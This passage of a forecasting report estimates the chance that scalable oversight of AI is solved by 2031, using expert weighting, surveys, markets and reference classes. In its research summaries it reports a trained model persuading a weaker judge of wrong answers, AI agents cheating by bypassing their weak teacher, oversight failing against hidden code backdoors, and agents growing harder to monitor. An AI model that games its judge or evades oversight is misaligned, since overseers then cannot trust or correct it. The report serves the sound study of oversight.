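where s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers the four bins. T is 0 for a perfect match. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, taken from a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

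A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could be well calibrated and still say almost nothing. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that includes all the experts' values and the true answer. The information score is

I = Σ p × ln(p / r)

where r is the share of the background range that a bin takes up, and the analyst averages I over the questions. Halving the width of an expert's ranges adds about 0.6. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score.

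Suppose three experts each answer 20 test questions, so the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Their information scores roughly correspond to 90% ranges that cover 40%, 20% and 10% of the background range.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | T | Calibration | Information | Weight | Chance of a solution by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% | 20% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 21% | 40% |
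| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | Under 0.1% | 90% |

With equal weights, the panel's forecast is 50%. With Cooke's weights, it is 0.79 × 20% + 0.21 × 40%, or 24%. Expert C's 90% forecast has almost no effect because C gave the narrowest ranges but missed the true value half the time.

These weights are fragile. If one of B's three low misses had fallen inside B's range, B's calibration score would be 0.27, B's weight would be 40%, and the forecast would rise to 28%.

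The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent. Calleo shows that if their answers share a cause, one surprise can make every expert look badly calibrated. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, by Calleo's baseline estimates. If the 20 questions in the example were equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the simplest correction would halve each T, changing the weights to 52%, 45% and 3% and the forecast to 31%. An alignment panel would face this problem if its test questions were all about AI benchmarks, since a single jump in AI's abilities could affect every answer.

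#### Whether the weights help

Cooke and colleagues repeatedly used 80% of each study's test questions to weight the experts and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier tests for judging the method by its own scoring formula and for reusing the questions that had set the weights. Using separate questions for setting the weights and for testing fixes the second problem but not the first. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well as other methods or only slightly worse.

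The number of test questions also affects how well Cooke's weights work. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied them to a panel of AI models answering exam questions. With five test questions per subject, the panel got 85.85% right, less than the 86.52% from a scheme called global weighting. With fifty, it got 87.42%, more than global weighting's 86.78%. An alignment panel that can find only a handful of relevant test questions would probably do better with equal weights.

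### A yearly survey about one technical problem

Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked specialists every year when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Their survey is a good model for surveys about alignment because it concerns one unsolved technical problem that many organizations need to plan for.

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked experts how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years that can factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. They avoided asking about "useful" quantum computers because respondents would have imagined very different machines. The experts chose from seven ranges of probability, and Mosca and Piani calculated two averages, one from the bottom of each chosen range and one from the top. The table shows the 2024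 answers for the ten-year period.

| Answer | Experts | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 4 | 0% | 1% |
| Less than 5% | 11 | 1% | 5% |
| Less than 30% | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| About 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |
| More than 70% | 3 | 70% | 95% |
| More than 95% | 2 | 95% | 99% |
| More than 99% | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| **Average of 32 experts** | | **19%** | **34%** |

The next edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, had 26 respondents and estimated a 28–49% chance within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen.

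Mosca and Piani keep their survey's wording fixed, which lets them check the experts' consistency. A ten-year forecast made in 2019 and a five-year forecast made in 2024 both refer to 2029. Such pairs roughly match, and the match is closer among people who answered every year. Mosca and Piani also ask about the next important milestone, the chance of reaching it within one to fifteen years, and reasons why the whole project might take more than thirty years. One respondent never gave a probability above 50%, expecting that within 20 to 25 years somebody would either have built the machine or have found out what prevents it.

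PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a commentary by the security consultant Marin Ivezic, points out that the panel shrank from 37 people in 2023 to 26, none of them based in China. Ivezic argues that two or three people changing their answers could produce a dramatic headline. That seems exaggerated for the latest rise, in which the top of the range went from 34% to 49%. With 26 respondents, one person moving from "less than 30%" to "about 50%" adds 1.5 points, so three such changes would explain less than a third of the rise. Changes in who answered could explain more.

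Ivezic's stronger objection is that opinions collected once a year go out of date. Estimates of the hardware needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million quantum bits in 2019 to under one million in May 2025, and further reductions appeared soon after the 2025 survey closed. Ivezic recommends tracking such figures directly. Mosca and Piani disclose that their company sells protection against quantum attacks. An alignment survey would need a similar disclosure, because many of the people answering it would work for AI developers.

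### Questions that nobody can score for decades

A forecast for 2045 gives its author no feedback until 2045. A partial remedy is to ask about early indicators, events within a year or two that should help predict the final outcome. In late 2025, LEAP asked about a benchmark of hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which gave anyone relying on the same experts' later dates an immediate reason to move them earlier.

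An indicator can be noisy, though. A reader of the report noted that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and that earlier models had together already solved three different ones. Forecasters are sometimes right, too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

#### Predicting what other panelists will say

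Some questions will never have an objective answer, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid". An organizer can still score forecasts by asking panelists to predict how the panel will answer later. LEAP tried this in its first survey, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the progress made.

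The experts' average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as the scenario's probability. Bouchard objected that panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, and neither number measures the chance of an eruption.

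Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the question because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. The institute nonetheless changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid".

The answer can depend heavily on how a panelist reads the question. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't. The panelist could reasonably answer 20% (the chance of rapid progress), 26% (the expected share of votes for "rapid", or 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%) or 10% (the most likely share).

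Bouchard also criticized the scenarios because even the slow one included household robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, which might lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Murphy replied that "best matching" allowed people to choose "slow" if they expected even slower progress. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

A later LEAP question avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. In spring 2026, panelists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 80%. It is safer to ask panelists separately for their own probability and for the probability that most of the panel will agree.

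#### Conditional questions

LEAP also asked when the panel would reach that agreement, assuming it does so before 2100. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we drop that assumption and treat the median answers as one person's forecast, the chance is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and reaches 50% around 2057.

Conditional questions can also connect an early indicator to a distant outcome. Suppose a panelist gives a 30% chance that an oversight method passes a certain test by 2027, and puts the chance of a full solution by 2035 at 50% if it passes and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10%, or 22%. If the panelist says 40% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. In 2027 everyone will know which of the two conditional forecasts applies, years before anyone can score it. The other forecast can never be scored, because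 its condition won't have been met.

### Markets

A prediction market pays people to correct a wrong price, but for distant scientific questions the payment is often too small. Suppose every trader believes that a problem has a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2035, nine years away, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in nine years is worth about 70 cents today, so a trader will pay at most 35 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the answer is Yes, and the same for one that pays a dollar if it is No. If the Yes price is anywhere between 35 and 65 cents, none of them has a reason to trade. Some exchanges pay interest on money tied up in contracts, which narrows this range.

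Prices for unlikely events that resolve years from now may also stay too high. If a contract on an impossible event costs 5 cents, a trader can bet against it by paying 95 cents now to receive a dollar in nine years, but that returns only about 0.6% a year.

A market may have few traders. Mowshowitz didn't know the market on P versus NP existed until its price jumped in November, and Patrick McKenzie, who publicized the jump, had placed no trades and had no account on such sites. When experts stay away, a few buyers can set the price. Before using a price, a forecaster should check how much money it would take to move it by ten points. The forecaster should also check the resolution rules, since the prize market, for example, excludes disproofs.

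### AI models as forecasters

Forecasters will be tempted to use AI models because the models answer immediately and can consider a hundred problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) tested how well a model predicts its own success in research. On August 12, 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. It chose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, stated a probability for each, and then worked on them until September 1.

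The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50% and 0.09 for always forecasting 10%.

| Model's forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (18%) |
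| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were still useful for ranking which problems to try first. In 71% of pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher probability (a ranking score of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance). With only nine successes, the margin of error on that score is about 0.2 either way. Of the 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more, four were solved (24%), compared with 7% of the rest.

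Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible first step as a complete proof. A forecaster can correct for this by replacing the model's forecast with the success rate of problems it rated similarly. For forecasts of 70% or more, that rate was 23% (6 out of 26). The correction applies only to this model and this kind of problem. The study left out problems that the model gave less than a 50% chance, so it provides no evidence about those forecasts.

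Claude's 0.05% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, made shortly before a proof was announced, was too low, so lowering every AI forecast to correct for ChatGPT's overconfidence would have made it worse. The Brier score barely shows how much worse Claude's forecast was than the 0.8% that the Metaculus median implied. When the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.999 and 0.984, although the second probability is 16 times as high. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 7.6 and 4.8, so it is a better choice for questions about unlikely events.

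Because a model may fail to guess why someone is asking, as Claude did, an organizer can give it recent news about the problem and mix the question with others on the same subject. It also helps to word the question in several ways and to ask models from different companies. If a model gives a 5% probability of a solution by 2035 but names 2034 as its median year, the organizer should not give either answer much weight.

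### A questionnaire for scalable oversight

The form below uses the planted-flaw test described earlier as its resolution criterion. Half of the panel gets question 1 first and the other half gets question 2 first. Everyone answers both before seeing the base rates and completes the whole form again after the discussion.

> **The event** is an independent test in which reviewers using some oversight method catch at least 95% of 500 serious flaws planted in AI-written work that they could not check unaided, and wrongly flag at most 5% of 500 sound pieces.
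>
> 1. What is the probability that the event happens by the end of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045? What is the probability that it never happens?
> 2. By what year does the probability reach 10%, 50% and 90%? You may answer "never".
> 3. Here are the base rates from three reference classes. How much weight do you give each one, and why? Do you want to change your answers to questions 1 and 2?
> 4. What are your 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of the highest share of planted flaws that any method will catch in such a test by the end of 2027, with at most 5% false alarms?
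> 5. What is the probability of the event by the end of 2035 if that share is at least 80%, and if it is lower?
> 6. If the event happens, what is the probability that developers can then rely on the method for systems that may be trying to evade it?
> 7. What is the probability that more than half of this panel, if asked a year after the event, will say that developers can rely on the method for such systems?
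> 8. Which result in the next twelve months would change your answer for 2035 the most, and what would your new answer be?
> 9. Do you work for, own shares in or receive funding from an AI developer?

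## A worked forecast for scalable oversight

Suppose a company asks in December 2026 how likely it is that somebody will solve scalable oversight by the end of 2031. The forecast below gives 24% as an illustration, because its weights are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably change.

### The criterion

The criterion combines a test with a panel, so that a method can't qualify by doing well on the test alone.

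> By December 31, 2031, will reviewers using some oversight method pass the independent planted-flaw test described earlier, catching at least 95% of the flaws and wrongly flagging at most 5% of the sound pieces? And will most of a panel of 51 randomly chosen AI safety researchers then agree that the method would work on other tasks?

The strongest AI model on public sale at the time has to plant the flaws, so a method that can only handle the models of 2026 won't count in 2031. Each developer gets one registered attempt a year. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the panel decides alone. Developers don't have to be using the method for it to count.

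### Ten years of work

The problem got its name in June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents. One concerned goals that take too many resources to check often, which the paper's summary called "scalable supervision". *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) announced the paper a day later and called the problem "scalable oversight", giving the example of an AI system that learns from human feedback but would annoy people if it asked for feedback too often.

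*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) later defined the problem more ambitiously, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In its experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. A forecaster who prefers this later definition could call the problem four years old instead of ten.

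#### Debate

In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone will recognize it once an opponent points it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while people who heard a single AI argue for one answer did not improve. When groups voted, with some votes weighted more than others, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the groups were far from a 95% catch rate.

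Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had one model propose an answer and another criticize it, on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Both conditions held in three of the five pairs of models. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

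Google DeepMind has also used debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy did not fall afterward. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left without a critic. The critics needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, they won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, which the judge favored.

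#### Weak-to-strong training

Here a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people teaching a superhuman system. The score is again the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) compared people and AI agents at developing such methods. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

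The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score. The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer.

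None of this work has clearly reached everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of safety methods for AI agents, considers it too early to rank debate against alternative methods.

### Three estimates

The window runs for five years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031.

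| Reference class | Calculation | Chance within five years | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered mathematical conjectures, with a half-life of 117 years | 1 − 2^(−5/117) | 2.9% | 0.5 | 1.5 points |
| A problem of unknown difficulty that has been open for ten years | 5 / (10 + 5) | 33% | 0.3 | 10.0 points |
| An effort clock, with total effort growing at g = 0.2 | 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5) | 63% | 0.2 | 12.6 points |
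| **Combined forecast** | | | **1.0** | **24%** |

The conjectures get half the weight because they are the only real problems in the table with real waiting times. They are still a loose match for scalable oversight. Bergal suggests using them for AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones, and scalable oversight is mostly an experimental problem whose target keeps changing.

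The formula for unknown difficulty uses only the problem's age. It gets a weight of 0.3 because, unlike the famous conjectures, scalable oversight didn't get on a list by resisting solution, so it may be much easier. The effort clock gets 0.2 because much of the work on the problem is recent. A higher weight would be hard to defend, since the formula would give an impossible problem the same odds.

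Real waiting times therefore account for only 1.5 of the 24 points. The other 22.5 come from two formulas whose results depend mostly on their starting assumptions.

#### Is 22% the right growth rate?

A g of 0.2 corresponds to growth of about 22% a year, because ln 1.22 is 0.2. Technical AI safety organizations had the equivalent of about 300 full-time researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, a growth rate of 26% a year. An exponential curve fitted to the counts since 2010 grows at 21% a year for people and 24% for organizations. The counts miss many academics and people who do safety research without calling it that, but 22% is a fair summary. Using 26% instead would raise the combined forecast by only one point.

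Publications have grown much faster. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 101 AI safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025, as classified by an AI model, which is growth by a factor of 2.7 a year. Some of that growth reflects larger conferences and established researchers moving into the subject. Only about 7% of the safety papers since 2019 were mainly about scalable oversight, so growth in the whole field may also be a poor guide to growth in scalable oversight.

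### What changes the answer

Each row of the next table makes one change to the original forecast and leaves everything else alone.

| Change | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Give the conjectures 0.3 and unknown difficulty 0.5 | 30% |
| Date the problem from 2022 | 31% |
| Raise g to 0.35 because AI does more of the work | 28% |
| Multiply the hazard rate for conjectures by seven | 32% |
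| Require two years of successful use by developers | 17% |
| Add 100 imaginary years of failure to the formulas for unknown difficulty and effort | 6% |

Some evidence supports raising g. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on tests of alignment failures. Anthropic's own training closed 72% of it in the released version. If g is 0.35, total effort doubles every two years and the effort clock gives 83%.

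That adds only four points to the combined forecast. No value of g can raise the forecast above 31%, because the other two estimates don't depend on effort and together have 80% of the weight. A forecaster who expects AI to transform this research has to change the weights or apply a speedup to the conjectures as well. AI's results on open mathematical problems suggested the factor of seven, as described earlier, but there is little evidence that it applies to a problem without a proof checker.

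Requiring two years of use means the method has to exist by the end of 2029. That leaves three years to find it, and the estimates fall to 1.8%, 23% and 45%.

The last row matters most because the unadjusted formula for unknown difficulty gives a one-year-old problem an even chance of being solved within another year, which is far too high for most research. Adding 100 imaginary years of ordinary effort cuts the estimate for scalable oversight from 33% to 4%, and the effort-clock estimate from 63% to 14%. Fast recent progress on narrow versions of the problem is a reason to prefer the unadjusted figures, but a weak one, because those versions had answer keys.

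### If nobody has solved it by 2031

Each weight can be read as the probability that its description of the problem is right, so the weights should change as time passes. After five years without a solution, each new weight is the old weight times the probability of that outcome under its description, divided by the sum of these products across all the descriptions.

| Description | Weight in 2026 | Chance of no solution by 2031 | Product | Weight in 2031 | Chance of a solution in 2032–2036 |
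|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like a remembered conjecture | 0.5 | 97% | 0.485 | 0.64 | 2.9% |
| Of unknown difficulty | 0.3 | 67% | 0.200 | 0.26 | 25% |
| Solved at the pace of total effort | 0.2 | 37% | 0.074 | 0.10 | 63% |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.759** | **1.0** | **15%** |

If five years pass without a solution, the effort clock loses half its weight because it gave a solution the highest probability. The estimate for unknown difficulty also falls, from 33% to 25%, because the problem would then be 15 years old. The forecast for the next five years is therefore 15%, well below the first forecast, even though the field would have kept growing.

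The same calculation gives a 35% chance of a solution by the end of 2036, but the chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2055. It rises slowly because, if the problem stays unsolved long enough to make the two faster descriptions unlikely, it probably behaves like an old conjecture.

### Two pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, forecasters imagine that their forecast turned out to be wrong and write down how it happened. A forecast of 24% can be too low or too high, so it needs a pre-mortem for each case.

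**The 24% forecast was too low.** In this scenario, it is 2029 and a method has passed the test. The breakthrough came from thousands of AI agents running experiments that no human team would have had time for. The agents of 2026 had needed a score to optimize, and somebody found one for research plans and other work with no clear right answer. The winning method also needed few resources because, as Elasky and colleagues had found, one good critique provided most of the benefit if the judge checked it. The forecaster had put half the weight on mathematical conjectures, most of which only a few specialists worked on, and had treated agents as a small addition to the human workforce.

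**24% was too high.** Suppose it is the end of 2031, and the best method catches 60% of the planted flaws. Every year brought good results on tasks with answer keys, but few carried over to other tasks. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model improved at first and then stalled because of its weak teacher's bias, a limit that *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) had derived for a simplified case. Judges did not learn to resist persuasion as quickly as debaters learned to persuade them.

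Meanwhile, the systems to be supervised kept improving. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when a system is stronger than its overseer. At a rating difference of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger side scores about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and 10% of the time in a game about hidden backdoors in code. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The forecaster's effort clock counted the work on oversight but not the growth of the task.

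### What should move the forecast before 2031

The absence of news is also evidence. If 2028 ends with no solution and no other news, the same updating gives a 14% chance of a solution in the remaining three years.

For other observations, the forecaster can estimate how many times likelier each would be if a solution were coming by 2031 than if it weren't, and multiply the odds by that ratio. A forecast of 24% means odds of about 0.32. If a result is three times as likely when a solution is coming, the odds rise to about 0.95 and the forecast to 49%. The ratios below are guesses, and it is better to write them down before the results arrive.

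| Observation | Ratio | Forecast if it happened now |
|---|---|---|
| A method clearly improves a production model on work that has no answer key | 3 | 49% |
| In an independent test like the one in the criterion, some method catches 80% of the flaws | 2 | 39% |
| A leading developer relies on such a method, and outside auditors confirm that it works | 1.5 | 32% |
| AI agents become harder to monitor for another year | 0.7 | 18% |
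| Human judges do worse after debates between newer models than they did in 2026 | 0.5 | 14% |

The monitoring row already has its first data point. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. A forecaster who set the weights before reading this should now be nearer 18% than 24%.

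These observations overlap, so multiplying all the ratios together would count some evidence twice. A method that improves a production model would probably also do well in an independent test. Higher scores on mathematics or programming alone should barely change the forecast, because researchers expect them whether or not the harder tasks are solved.

### The forecast as a range

The result can fairly be reported as 24%, with a range from 6% to 32%. The lower end applies if new research problems usually take generations of ordinary effort, and the upper end if AI will speed up this work as much as it sped up mathematics. The 17% figure isn't comparable because it is for a stricter question.

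The central figure of 24% is close to the top of the range, which is a reason to distrust it. The changes that raise it add at most eight percentage points, while one plausible change to the starting assumptions lowers it by 18, to 6%. A forecaster who finds the 6% and 24% versions equally convincing should say 15%.
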